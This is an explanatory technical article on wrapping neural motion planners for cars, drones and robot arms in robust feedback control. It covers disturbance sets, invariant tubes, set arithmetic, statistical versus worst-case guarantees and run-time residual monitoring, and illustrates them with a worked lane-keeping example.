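# Bounding learned motion planners with robust control: disturbance sets, safety envelopes and collision guarantees

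## Learned planners, feedback control and the meaning of a safe region

Motion planning is the problem of choosing how a machine should move to reach its goal without hitting anything. Classical planners search a map or solve an optimisation problem. Many cars, drones and robot arms now use a neural network instead, which takes in camera images, a description of the scene or a written instruction and outputs a motion. These networks are fast and can handle scenes that engineers would struggle to capture in rules, but it is hard to prove anything about what they will output. *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez et al., 2026), a survey of learned planners for robot arms, lists safety guarantees among the open problems, along with poor performance in scenes unlike the training data.

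Robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with bounded uncertainty, can avoid this difficulty without analyzing or modifying the network's internals. An engineer assumes a bound on everything that can push the machine off course, calculates how far the machine can stray from a planned motion while feedback corrects it, and accepts only plans that leave at least that much room. As long as the assumptions hold, the network can be wrong about many things without causing a collision. A car keeping to its lane illustrates the concepts.

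### The car, the plan and the wind

Control engineers describe the car in time steps of, say, a tenth of a second:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

The state x(k) contains the relevant information about the car at step k, such as its distance from the lane centre, its heading and its speed. The input u(k) is the steering and acceleration command. The disturbance w(k) represents effects the command does not account for, such as crosswind, a sloping road or tyres with less grip than in the model. The function f gives the next state. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, use this model and assume that w(k) always lies in a known bounded set W, the disturbance set. All their guarantees are conditional on that assumption.

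A stripped-down version keeps only the sideways distance y from the lane centre. Suppose that a gust moves the car by at most 2 cm per step and that steering can move it back:

y(k+1) = y(k) + u(k) + w(k), with |w(k)| ≤ 2 cm

If the lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 1.9 m, there are 80 cm to spare on either side. (A real controller has to deal with heading and speed as well.)

The planner proposes a reference trajectory, which is a list of future states with times attached. The tracking controller compares the actual state with that reference and steers to reduce the difference. In the toy model, with the lane centre as reference, it might apply u(k) = −0.2 y(k). *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for learned driving models. The network outputs waypoints, the tracking controller turns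 them into commands and applies the first one, and the network then plans again from the latest camera images. In the system of Nath and colleagues, the planner may have millions of parameters, while the tracking controller receives only the differences between the current state and the next few reference points and has at most about a hundred neurons, which is small enough for existing software to bound its behaviour.

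### What learned planners output, and what imitation leaves out

A diffusion planner starts from a random sequence of states and removes noise step by step until a trajectory remains. *DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) trains one by adding noise to example trajectories and penalising the squared difference between the network's reconstruction and the original. A flow-matching planner learns a velocity field that can carry random noise to a trajectory in one or a few steps (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025, *SafeFlowMatcher*). Vision-language models take images and text as input. Nath and colleagues gave a general-purpose one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a picture of a scene and a prompt, then joined the positions it returned with straight lines. Models built for driving combine these approaches. The planner in *nuReasoning* (2026) uses a vision-language model and flow matching to produce ten waypoints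 over five seconds, and the one in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) outputs 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, a tenth of a second apart, which a simple vehicle model converts into a path.

Most of these networks learn by imitating recorded motions, but resemblance to a good driver is a poor measure of safety. If half the drivers in the data pass a parked van on the left and half on the right, the plan with the smallest average error runs into the van. *RAPiD* (2026) describes this failure. Diffusion and flow-matching planners largely avoid it because they sample one option instead of averaging them. But Zhang and colleagues found that the plans of VaVAM, a flow-matching planner, lay closer to the human path in simulated drives that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 m away) than in drives it completed (2.0 m).

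Imitation does not make a plan physically possible either. Bouvier and colleagues call a trajectory admissible if some sequence of allowed inputs produces every one of its transitions. A car pointing straight down its lane can move sideways by perhaps 4 cm in a tenth of a second at the limit of its tyres, so a plan that puts it 30 cm to the left in that time is inadmissible. Admissible next states are a very small part of all conceivable ones, so a planner that generates plans from noise will rarely produce exactly admissible ones. Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of VaVAM's waypoints broke a limit on turning rate, acceleration or jerk. Smoothing the plans removed the violations and raised the simulator's driving score from 23.1 to 39.6, although the plans' average distance from the human path changed by only about 3 cm. A planner can instead output accelerations and curvatures, as the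 *Alpamayo-R1* model does, which makes its path follow a vehicle model from the start. The real car still has to match that model, and Bouvier and colleagues add that sequences of inputs are jagged and harder for a network to predict than sequences of states.

A learned planner can also drift when a small error takes the car to a state that no demonstrator visited, where the network errs more. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs imitation problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system damps out disturbances by itself. It proves that any smooth, deterministic policy learned from the demonstrations alone still makes errors in execution that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the number of steps. The proof pairs two systems that a learner cannot tell apart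 using the data, where imitating the expert of one destabilises the other. This is a worst-case result. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the exponential growth, and in the paper's simulations diffusion policies and policies that commit to several actions at once did much better. The proof also assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics f, whereas a tracking controller is designed using f.

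Current driving models show something like this drift. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on ordinary turns at junctions. Given single frames from a human drive, four leading models planned 86 to 95% of the turns correctly. When those four and two others drove by themselves in photorealistic simulators, they completed 36% on average, even when judged by a more lenient rule. Shifting the car 5 cm sideways at the junction entry made almost no difference, but rotating it by 4° made a model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed. Drift is less of a problem on straight roads because most of the models steer the car back into line there.

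### Safe, reachable and invariant sets

The *safe set* contains every state that violates no constraint. For the car in its lane, it is |y| ≤ 80 cm. Membership depends only on the present state, so a state in the set can still lead to an unavoidable collision. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives the example of a robot heading for a wall. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the robot needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m, so at 15 m from a stopped truck it has not yet violated a constraint but will hit the truck unless it can swerve. Derajić therefore reserves "safe" for sets of states from which some control can avoid collisions indefinitely. Usage varies across the literature, so a guarantee of staying in "the safe set" may mean different things in different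 papers.

The *reachable set* contains all states the system can be in at a given time, across all allowed starts, inputs and disturbances. If the toy car starts at the lane centre and nobody corrects the steering, it can be anywhere within 2k cm of the centre after k steps. Four seconds of wind can push it to the lane's edge. For realistic systems the exact set is usually too hard to compute, so Nath and colleagues compute boxes that are certain to contain it. If the box lies inside the safe set, so does every state the system can reach. If the box touches an obstacle, the result is inconclusive, because the system may really be able to hit the obstacle or the box may just be too big.

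A *robustly invariant set* is one that the controlled system never leaves, whatever disturbance from W occurs. With the correction u(k) = −0.2 y(k), the toy car obeys y(k+1) = 0.8 y(k) + w(k). If it is within 10 cm of the centre now, it is within 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10 cm at the next step, and so at every step after that. Feedback therefore keeps the car within a fixed band, whereas without feedback the region grew without limit. Such a region around a whole reference trajectory is an envelope, which papers also call a tube or a funnel.

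A *Lipschitz constant* limits how much a function's output can change relative to a change in its input. The function g has Lipschitz constant L if ‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all a and b. If the driven path, as a function of the plan, has L = 2, then moving the plan by 10 cm moves the driven path by at most 20 cm. Nath and colleagues use this Lipschitz constant to bound how much the motion changes when they replace the network's plan with a similar one that they have verified. They need only that L is finite, but it also has to be small for the margin to be practical. With L = 1000, the same 10 cm change in the plan would give a bound of 100 m, which is too large to be useful on a road.

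### Model predictive control and control barrier functions

*Model predictive control* (MPC) combines planning and correction. At every step, the controller uses the model to optimise a short future trajectory under the constraints, applies the first input, and repeats the process from the newly measured state. A car might plan three seconds of steering and carry out only the first tenth of a second. However, a plan can satisfy every constraint within its horizon and still end at full speed just short of an obstacle. The standard remedy, as Derajić explains, is a terminal constraint, which requires the last predicted state to lie in a set where the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely, for instance at a standstill in free space. At the next step, the controller can then drop the first step of the old plan and add one inside that set, so it always has a valid plan. This argument assumes an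 accurate model and fixed constraints, so moving or newly discovered obstacles require further measures.

A *control barrier function* expresses safety as a speed limit on approaching danger. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, take a function h that is positive inside a set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, and require at every moment an input for which

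dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Let h be the gap in metres between the car and the lane marking, and let α(h) equal h per second. Then a car 50 cm from the marking may drift towards it at no more than 50 cm/s, a car 10 cm away at no more than 10 cm/s, and a car at the marking must stop drifting. Under disturbances the inequality has to hold for the worst w in W. A safety filter can enforce the condition by solving a small optimisation problem for the input closest to the one that the planner or tracking controller asked for.

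Finding a valid h is the hard part. A real car's steering changes its heading before its position, so h must account for heading as well as the gap to the marking. The required input must also lie within the limits of the steering and brakes. A network trained to serve as h may still be invalid, because training checks the inequality only at sampled states. In a test by Nath and colleagues, a learned barrier function kept 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs safe.

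### Worst-case and statistical guarantees

A worst-case guarantee covers every disturbance sequence drawn from W. Under a statistical guarantee, the motion stays safe with a stated probability, such as 99%, if the disturbances are distributed as they were in the tests. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical guarantee for a neural tracking controller. It uses conformal prediction, which turns errors on held-out trials into a bound for new trials, provided that the old and new trials are statistically interchangeable. Nath and colleagues object that feedback and changing conditions often violate this assumption.

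Statistical methods scale to larger systems and don't need a hard bound on the wind, but they handle rare, persistent pushes badly. In the toy model, suppose each gust pushes the car 2 cm to the left or right with equal chance. To get from the lane centre to within 1.2 mm of the left edge of the 10 cm band in twenty steps, the car needs twenty leftward gusts in a row. This happens about once in a million runs with random gusts, but every time with a steady leftward wind. Nath and colleagues found a similar problem with a simulated drone flying past an obstacle for 100 steps. A million random simulations produced only seven collisions, whereas a single calculation of the reachable set flagged the danger because the set overlapped the obstacle.

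The worst-case method gives a stronger guarantee but is more cautious, since it rejects any plan that some improbable sequence of gusts could spoil. The guarantee also covers only disturbances in W. If a lorry's wake pushes the car by 5 cm in one step, the car is no longer guaranteed to stay within the 10 cm band, whereas a probability estimated from real roads might have taken some lorry wakes into account.

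### Two senses of staying near a safe trajectory

Suppose that engineers have verified one reference trajectory for the car, straight down the lane centre. "Staying near" it can mean that the network's plan stays near the verified reference. It can also mean that the executed motion stays near the plan. Restricting the network's output secures the former, and feedback secures the latter. The distance that matters for a collision is the one from the car to the verified reference, and it is at most the sum of the two:

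distance(car, reference) ≤ distance(car, plan) + distance(plan, reference)

With 80 cm of room and a tracking error of up to 10 cm, the network may shift the plan by up to 70 cm. Neither bound ensures safety alone. Wind can push a car across the lane marking even if its plan follows the lane centre perfectly. For this reason, *PC-Diffuser* (2026) certifies the trajectory that the vehicle will execute, not the raw waypoints. An accurate tracking controller, meanwhile, will follow a bad plan into a wall. The usual remedy is constraint tightening, which shrinks the safe set by the size of the envelope. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) applies the same tightening when building the reference trajectory as when following it.

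The terms of the sum are not independent. The 10 cm figure assumes that the car could follow the plan exactly if there were no wind. If the network plans a sideways jump of 30 cm, the car cannot follow it even without wind, and the tracking bound fails unless the designer has ruled out such plans or counted the mismatch as part of the disturbance.

Nath and colleagues' experiments separate the effect of feedback from the effect of checking plans before execution. On a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, 78.5% of 126 plans from a diffusion planner were safe when executed without feedback, and 94.4% were safe when the tracking controller followed them. For a flow-matching planner, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5% of 108 plans. When the vision-language model planned for a wheeled robot, only 16% of 50 trials were safe with the tracking controller. In all three cases, letting the controller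 follow only plans whose computed reachable sets were clear of obstacles raised safety to a certified 100% for the chosen set of starting states.

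## How disturbance sets are written, measured and checked

The lane example assumed that a gust moves the car by at most 2 cm per step. For a real vehicle, someone has to justify that number, which must also cover effects other than wind. The disturbance set must be large enough for the guarantee to hold but small enough to leave the planner room to maneuver.

### What goes into the set

Engineers often write the next state as the model's prediction plus an error:

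x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), 0) + w(k)

The disturbance w(k) contains everything the model leaves out, and the shape of its set depends on how each effect enters the state. Wind exerts a force, so it changes velocity and position together. An unmodelled acceleration d that lasts for one step of length Δt adds Δt·d to the velocity and ½Δt²·d to the position. With d up to 1 m/s² and steps of 0.1 s, these changes are at most 0.1 m/s and 0.5 cm. The same gust causes both, so the possible pairs lie on a line segment, and a box that lets the two vary independently includes pairs that no gust could produce. *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* (2026), which studies a motorised pointing mount, preserves this link by writing the disturbance as E·d, where the matrix E converts an acceleration into a change of state. A sensor error or linearisation remainder that does not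 pass through E needs its own bounded term.

The effect of an error in payload or friction depends on what the machine is doing. Suppose a drone's model assumes a mass of 1 kg, but the drone carries an extra 0.2 kg. The 9.8 N of thrust that should make it hover now gives an upward acceleration of only 8.2 m/s² against gravity's 9.8 m/s², so the drone accelerates downwards at 1.6 m/s². Unlike the error from gusts, this error has the same sign at every step. An error in friction scales the predicted effect of a car's brakes, so it matters little while the car coasts and a great deal in an emergency stop. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) converts a set of possible model parameters into a disturbance set that changes as the estimates improve. It also computes the error only over states that the system can reach in the next few steps, which gives a smaller set than taking the worst case over all allowed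 states. In *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026), the disturbance set is a ball whose radius rises linearly with the largest control signal allowed.

Delay can enter w(k) the same way. If a steering command arrives one step late, the car carries out u(k−1) instead of u(k), and w(k) includes the difference. In the toy model, if the steering input can change by at most 0.5 cm per step, a one-step delay adds at most 0.5 cm to the gust. A designer who knows the delay exactly can avoid this addition by storing the previous command as part of the state.

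Measurement error needs separate treatment because it does not push the car at all. The controller reacts to it, and the reaction moves the car. If the sensor reads y + v when the car is at y, the controller steers by −0.2(y + v), and the toy model becomes

y(k+1) = 0.8 y(k) − 0.2 v(k) + w(k)

If the sensor error v is at most 5 cm in either direction, the false corrections it causes add at most 1 cm per step, and the band in which the car stays grows from 10 to 15 cm. Treating the sensor error as a push of up to 5 cm per step would give a band of 35 cm.

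For this reason, Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *System-level Safety Guard*, use three boxes: one for the prediction error of a learned model, one for sensor noise and one for actuator disturbance. From a measurement, their controller computes every state the robot might be in and every command the actuators might carry out. It passes both sets through the model, then adds the prediction error. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, put modelling errors, external pushes, sensor noise and actuator faults into a single W. This is enough for testing in simulation, which is their purpose, because a simulator can apply each effect where it occurs. Errors of the planning network and the movements of other road users need their own bounds, which wind measurements do not help to set.

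### Adding and subtracting sets

Three operations do most of the work. The *Minkowski sum* of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other:

A ⊕ B = {a + b : a in A, b in B}

It combines independent disturbances. The *Pontryagin difference* goes the other way and contains the points that stay inside A whatever element of B is added:

A ⊖ B = {x : x + b is in A for every b in B}

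This is the operation behind constraint tightening. For the car, [−80, 80] ⊖ [−10, 10] = [−70, 70], which is why the network could shift its plan by 70 cm. The *support function* measures how far a set extends in a direction a of length one:

h(a) = the largest value of aᵀs over all s in the set

The support function of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the two sets' support functions, so engineers can often avoid constructing the combined set. If a wall requires aᵀx ≤ b, the tightened constraint on the plan is aᵀz ≤ b − h(a). *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (Calafiore, 2026) sets out this tightening for general flat-sided constraints.

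A robot on a floor might face wind that moves it by up to 0.03 m per step along each axis and a model error of up to 0.02 m in any direction. The wind set is a box, the model-error set is a disc, and their sum is a square with rounded corners. The sum extends 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05 m along each axis and 0.03 × √2 + 0.02 ≈ 0.062 m along the diagonal. To allow for one step's disturbance, the robot therefore needs 0.05 m of clearance from a wall parallel to an axis and about 0.062 m from a wall at 45°.

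Software has to store such a set in some standard form, and each form suits some operations better than others.

| Shape | What the computer stores | Minkowski sum | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | centre and half-widths | add the half-widths | loose once the dynamics rotate it |
| Ellipsoid | centre and a matrix | enclose the result in a new ellipsoid | looser with every sum |
| Polytope | flat faces or corners | exact | slow in many dimensions |
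| Zonotope | centre and a list of generators | join the two lists | symmetric shapes only, and the list grows |

A zonotope is the set of points c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, where c is the centre, the vectors gᵢ are the generators and each βᵢ lies between −1 and 1. For the rounded square, the smallest enclosing box has 3.6% more area than the exact set, and the smallest enclosing ellipse, a circle, has 27% more. Replacing the disc with an octagon that encloses it gives a zonotope with four generators and 0.7% more area than the exact set. Ellipsoids are better suited to Gaussian noise because its confidence regions are ellipsoids. *Ellipsotopes* (Kousik, Dai and Gao, 2021) combines the two forms for systems that have both kinds of uncertainty, but the combined form takes somewhat more computation.

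Zonotopes are popular because they take little storage even in many dimensions. *On Computing the Minkowski Difference of Zonotopes* (Althoff, 2015) gives the number of faces of a zonotope with p generators in n dimensions as twice the number of ways to choose n − 1 generators from p. With six state variables and 30 generators, that is 285,012 faces, while the zonotope takes only 186 numbers to store. However, in more than two dimensions, subtracting one zonotope from another (the Pontryagin difference) generally does not produce a zonotope, so the software must either compute the faces or accept an approximation.

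### From measurements to a bound

Physical limits are the simplest source of a bound. A manufacturer knows the largest payload and the fastest steering rate, and an operator can ground a drone above a certain wind speed. Such limits hold for any sequence of disturbances, including a steady push, but they are usually larger than necessary.

Recorded runs can give a tighter set. For every recorded step, an engineer computes the residual

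r(k) = x(k+1) − f(x(k), u(k), 0)

and looks for the smallest set that contains all the residuals. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) uses this residual to identify disturbance sets for a pole balanced on a cart, a chemical reactor and a quadrotor. It adds the requirement that the reachable sets over several steps contain the recorded data too, so the resulting W is not guaranteed to be the smallest for its chosen centre.

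*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) uses linear programming to find small uncertainty sets, and distinguishes several senses in which a model can cover the data. In one, every measurement must lie in the model's reachable set for that step. In a stricter one, a single sequence of disturbances must reproduce the whole run. In the paper's example, one push moves a pendulum from rest to an angle of either +a or −a, where it remains for the next measurement. The reachable set at both steps is {−a, +a}, so checking each step separately would also allow a jump from +a to −a, which the pendulum cannot make. The weaker sense is enough to show that the pendulum never touches a fixed obstacle, but requirements that link several steps need the stricter one.

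Set-membership estimation uses data to narrow the range of possible models, given a bound on the disturbance. Suppose steering is more or less effective than the toy model assumes, so that y(k+1) = y(k) + b·u(k) + w(k) with b unknown and |w(k)| ≤ 2 cm. A command of 10 cm moves the car 9 cm, which is possible only if b is between 0.7 and 1.1. A command of −10 cm then moves it −11.5 cm, which requires b to be between 0.95 and 1.35. To fit both observations, b must be between 0.95 and 1.1. If the model uses b = 1.025 and commands are at most 10 cm, the remaining uncertainty in b causes an error of at most 0.75 cm per step, which the engineer adds to W.

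The result depends on the assumed gust bound. If the engineer had assumed |w(k)| ≤ 1 cm, the two ranges would have been 0.8 to 1.0 and 1.05 to 1.25, and no value of b would have fitted both. An empty set at least reveals the mistake, but with less informative data, a bound that is too small can leave a narrow range that excludes the true value. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) makes the same dependence explicit and mentions variants that learn the disturbance bound along with the parameters. For noise without a hard bound, *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) derives a parameter set that contains the true values with high probability.

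Estimating a model and predicting future motion also use disturbances differently. Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* that the disturbances in recorded data are already fixed, and better knowledge of them narrows the set of models that fit. Future disturbances remain random however much data there is. The paper's method starts from a deliberately large disturbance set and shrinks it using estimates of past disturbances.

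A Lipschitz bound extends measured model errors to untested conditions. Suppose engineers test a car at speeds 2 m/s apart and find errors of at most 1 cm per step. If the error changes by at most 0.3 cm for each 1 m/s of speed, it is at most 1.3 cm anywhere between the tested speeds, since no speed there is more than 1 m/s from a test. The 0.3 is the Lipschitz constant, and it is hard to justify. Test data can only give a lower limit on the constant. An upper limit has to come from knowledge of the physics, and the true value can exceed that limit if the tyres suddenly lose grip.

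### Why covering each step is not enough

A set that contains every recorded disturbance may not contain the next one. For example, the bound might be the largest of 999 recorded gusts. If all the gusts, including the next, are independent and come from one distribution, the next gust is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it exceeds the bound with probability 1/1000, or 0.1%. This is the simplest case of conformal prediction.

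A disturbance set with 99.9% coverage of individual gusts fails on about one 100-step trajectory in eleven, because a gust can exceed it at any step. The union bound, which adds up the probabilities of the individual failures, puts the chance of at least one larger gust at no more than 10%. For independent gusts, Calafiore's formula gives the exact probability that all M new samples stay below the largest of N old ones, which is N/(N + M). With N = 999 and M = 100, that is 90.9%, so the failure probability is 9.1%.

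These figures are averages over all the datasets the engineer might have collected, including unlucky ones with no strong gusts. The same theory implies that in about one dataset in twenty, new gusts exceed the recorded maximum more than 0.3% of the time, three times the nominal rate. For those datasets, the probability of failure over 100 steps is at least 26%.

Treating a whole run as one sample fixes this. An engineer records 999 runs of 100 steps, notes the largest tracking error in each and uses the largest of these as the bound. By the same ranking argument, the probability that the next run exceeds the bound *at any step* is 0.1%. The runs must be independent and future runs must come from the same distribution, but gusts within a run can be dependent, for example by coming in long spells from one side. Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025) use this construction in *Conformal Prediction-Based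 MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*. Because errors usually grow over a prediction, they also divide the error at each step by its typical size, which they estimate from separate runs. Otherwise the last few steps would set the bound for every step.

If gusts are independent from step to step, the union bound and the whole-run method need about the same amount of data. For a 1% failure rate over 100 steps, the union bound requires 9,999 single gusts, and the whole-run method requires 99 runs, which contain 9,900. The whole-run method has the advantage when errors within a run are related. One stormy run may then produce twenty large errors, which the union bound treats as twenty separate risks. In simulations of a point mass with 15-step predictions, Calafiore calibrated a tube on 2,500 runs, leaving out the 100 most extreme. The resulting guarantee, with 95% confidence, was that a new run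 would leave the tube with probability at most 4.71%. Between 3.9% and 4.7% of 80,000 further runs did so. The tube's total width was 17% less than that of a tube with separate bounds for each step when the disturbances were largely unrelated in time, and 45% less at the strongest correlation tested.

The benefit for the controller was much smaller. Calafiore had to enlarge the tube again to ensure that one plan could safely follow another. With strongly correlated disturbances, the controller had a valid plan from 407 of 475 starting states, compared with 395 using the separate bounds. The certificate also covers only one prediction. The risk bound adds up over successive plans, and at 4.71% per plan it exceeds 100% at the 22nd.

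Researchers can also test a finished controller on whole runs, without an explicit error bound. Curcio and colleagues simulate randomly drawn conditions until they find a failure or can state, with a chosen confidence, that failures are rare. Supporting a failure rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence takes 688 runs without a failure. The result covers only the conditions the simulator draws from.

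### Learning the distribution of the error

Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, go beyond a single bound and estimate how likely each size of error is. They consider systems that are linear, or that feedback can make linear, with noise drawn independently at each step from one unknown distribution. They do assume that the noise stays within a known set. Under linear feedback the tracking error follows

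e(k+1) = A e(k) + G w(k)

where A describes the dynamics with the controller switched on and G says how the noise enters. The planned path does not appear in the equation, so one calculation made in advance serves every plan.

From N recorded runs, they take the N errors at a given step and consider every distribution within a distance ε of this sample. The distance is the Wasserstein distance: the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that the true distribution lies within this range with a chosen confidence if

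ε = g + φ √(ln(1/β₂) / 2N)

Here g bounds the expected distance between the sample and the truth, φ is the largest distance between any two possible errors, and β₂ is one part of the permitted chance that the statement is wrong. For φ = 1 m and β₂ = 0.001, the second term is 5.9 cm with 1,000 runs and 0.2 mm with 100 million. The term g shrinks more slowly when the state has many dimensions, so the method learns separate estimates for the quantities that matter, such as position alone.

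Repeating this at every step would use up the permitted chance of error over a long enough motion. Gracia and colleagues therefore do it at only a few steps, 20 in their experiments, and bound how much the distribution can change at the others. The bound stays finite because a stable controller makes the effects of old disturbances fade. If the toy car starts at the lane centre, all gusts after the first 39 steps can change the distribution of its error by less than 0.002 cm. This leads to their main theorem on the tube, which is that, with confidence 1 − β, the true distribution of the error lies in the calculated range at every step, for an unlimited time.

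To check a plan, the planner looks for the most dangerous distribution in that range. It moves the sample points nearest to an obstacle into it until the average distance moved, over all the sample points, reaches ε. If the nearest points are 1 cm away and ε is 0.1 mm, at most 1% of the probability can reach the obstacle.

In simulation with Gaussian noise and 100 million samples, the best version of this method found a path through a gap of width 0.3 in all 100 attempts, and through a gap of width 0.18 in 97. Two earlier planners that use only the mean and spread of the noise found no path through either gap. With non-Gaussian noise, the method's success rate for the 0.3 gap fell to 33%, while the earlier planners still found no path. The method's precision makes it slow. It took 24 seconds on average for the 0.3 gap with Gaussian noise, whereas a simpler check took a hundredth of a second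 in open scenes. In simulations of the paths the method found, 99 to 100% of runs succeeded.

The theorem guarantees less about a whole journey than these success rates might suggest. It covers the error's distribution at all times, but the planner limits the probability of a collision separately at each step. The paper gives its "safety probability threshold" as 0.01, which must mean the permitted risk, since the formula as printed would otherwise allow a plan with barely more than a 1% chance of being safe. A 1% risk at each of 100 steps gives a union bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing about the trajectory. The assumption of independent noise also excludes a wind that blows steadily from one side for an unpredictable time. Collecting 100 million runs of 39 steps, at a tenth of a second per step, would take one robot about twelve years. For most machines the samples would have to come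 from a simulator, and the guarantee would then depend on the simulator's accuracy.

### Sets of the wrong size

In the toy model, every centimetre added to the largest gust adds 5 cm to the band on each side, because the controller removes only a fifth of the error per step. If the engineer doubles the bound from 2 to 4 cm to be cautious, the band grows to 20 cm on each side and the network may shift its plan by only 60 cm. With a bound of 16 cm, the band fills the whole lane and no plan passes. The earlier planners in the tests by Gracia and colleagues similarly failed at narrow gaps because their error bounds were too loose. Excessive caution can also be dangerous, for instance when a car that cannot find an acceptable plan stops on a motorway.

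A set that is too small gives no such sign. If gusts of 2.5 cm blow steadily from the left, the car drifts towards 12.5 cm from the centre, outside the 10 cm band, but the planner still accepts plans that leave only 10 cm of room. Most plans leave more room than they need, so the error shows only when a strong wind coincides with a tight plan.

### Checking the set while driving

A run-time monitor can check for this kind of error by computing the residual r(k) after each step and testing whether it lies in W. In the toy model, the residual is the distance the car moved minus the distance the steering should have moved it. If a lorry's wake pushes the car by 5 cm, the residual is 5 cm and the monitor raises an alarm. Kousik and colleagues describe a related fault-detection method that checks whether measurements lie in the system's computed reachable set.

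If W is a worst-case set, one residual outside it proves that an assumption was false. If W is a statistical set with 99.9% coverage, a single exceedance is weak evidence that anything is wrong, because at ten steps a second one will occur about every 100 seconds on average even when everything is in order. The monitor therefore has to count exceedances. If the steps are independent, five or more in 1,000 steps would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

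Sensor noise weakens the check considerably. The monitor has only measured positions, so its residual in the toy model is

w(k) + v(k+1) − v(k)

With sensor errors of up to 5 cm, a permitted gust of 2 cm can produce a residual of 12 cm, so the alarm threshold must be at least 12 cm to avoid false alarms. A gust of 20 cm can pass unnoticed if the sensor errors offset enough of it. A constant sensor error is worse because it cancels out of the formula. If the sensor always reads 30 cm too far to the right, the controller holds the car 30 cm to the left of the centre and every residual looks normal. Detecting this error requires a second sensor or a map.

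Some errors also appear only during certain maneuvers. A car coasting over ice behaves almost exactly as its model predicts. The wrong friction value shows up in the residual only when the car brakes or steers hard, which may be when it most needs grip. At 20 m/s, ice that allows only 2 m/s² of braking lengthens the stopping distance from 25 m to 100 m, so an alarm raised when braking begins comes too late for the car to stop before an obstacle 30 m ahead.

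The method always has this delay because the residual for step k requires the state at step k+1, by which time the disturbance has already acted. An alarm is useful only if the car still has a safe option after the disturbance. Calafiore proposes ensuring this in advance with a second, larger disturbance set. The controller plans with the tighter statistical tube, but it accepts a plan only if a backup controller could still keep the system safe after one step under any disturbance in the larger set. If the monitor detects that the motion has left the tighter tube, the backup controller takes over. For the car on ice, the larger set would have to include the loss of grip before the car braked, and the car would have to drive more slowly or keep a longer distance from the start.

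## Computing the envelope around a reference trajectory

Given a disturbance set, engineers can calculate how far the disturbances can push the machine from its reference trajectory while feedback corrects the error. For linear systems, they do this by adding sets. Nonlinear systems require other methods, which differ in how many state variables they can handle and how much they overestimate the envelope.

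### The error in a linear system

A linear model has the form

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

where A and B are known matrices. The reference trajectory z follows the same model without the disturbance, so z(k+1) = A z(k) + B v(k), where v(k) is the planned input. The tracking controller adds a correction proportional to the error e = x − z:

u(k) = v(k) + K e(k)

The matrix K is the feedback gain. Subtracting the equation for z from the one for x gives the error dynamics:

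e(k+1) = (A + BK) e(k) + w(k)

As in the error equation of Gracia and colleagues, the plan has dropped out, so one calculation covers every reference that obeys the model.

Write F for A + BK. If the machine starts exactly on the reference, its error is w(0) after one step and F w(0) + w(1) after two. After k steps it is

e(k) = w(k−1) + F w(k−2) + … + Fᵏ⁻¹ w(0)

Each disturbance can be any element of W, so the possible errors form a Minkowski sum:

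E(k) = W ⊕ FW ⊕ F²W ⊕ … ⊕ Fᵏ⁻¹W

Here FW is the set of all Fw with w in W. If the feedback is stabilising, meaning every eigenvalue of F has magnitude below one, the later terms shrink fast enough to keep the infinite sum bounded. The closure of this sum is the *minimal robustly invariant set*. It lies inside every other closed robustly invariant set, so no smaller envelope of constant shape can hold for all time with the same gain and W.

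### The lane example in full

Suppose the lane is still 3.5 m wide but the car is only 1.7 m wide, so its centre may move 0.9 m to either side. The disturbance bound is now 0.05 m per step, enough to include the lorry's wake. With A = B = 1 and K = −0.2, the error follows e(k+1) = 0.8 e(k) + w(k), and the infinite sum is a geometric series:

0.05 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.05 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.25 m

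A car that starts on the reference stays within 0.25 m of it. The worst case is a steady push of 0.05 m per step from one side. The error then approaches 0.25 m, where the correction of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 m per step cancels the push.

| Steps | Largest error with feedback | Largest error without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| 5 | 0.17 m | 0.25 m |
| 10 | 0.22 m | 0.50 m |
| 20 | 0.25 m | 1.00 m |
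| 50 | 0.25 m | 2.50 m |

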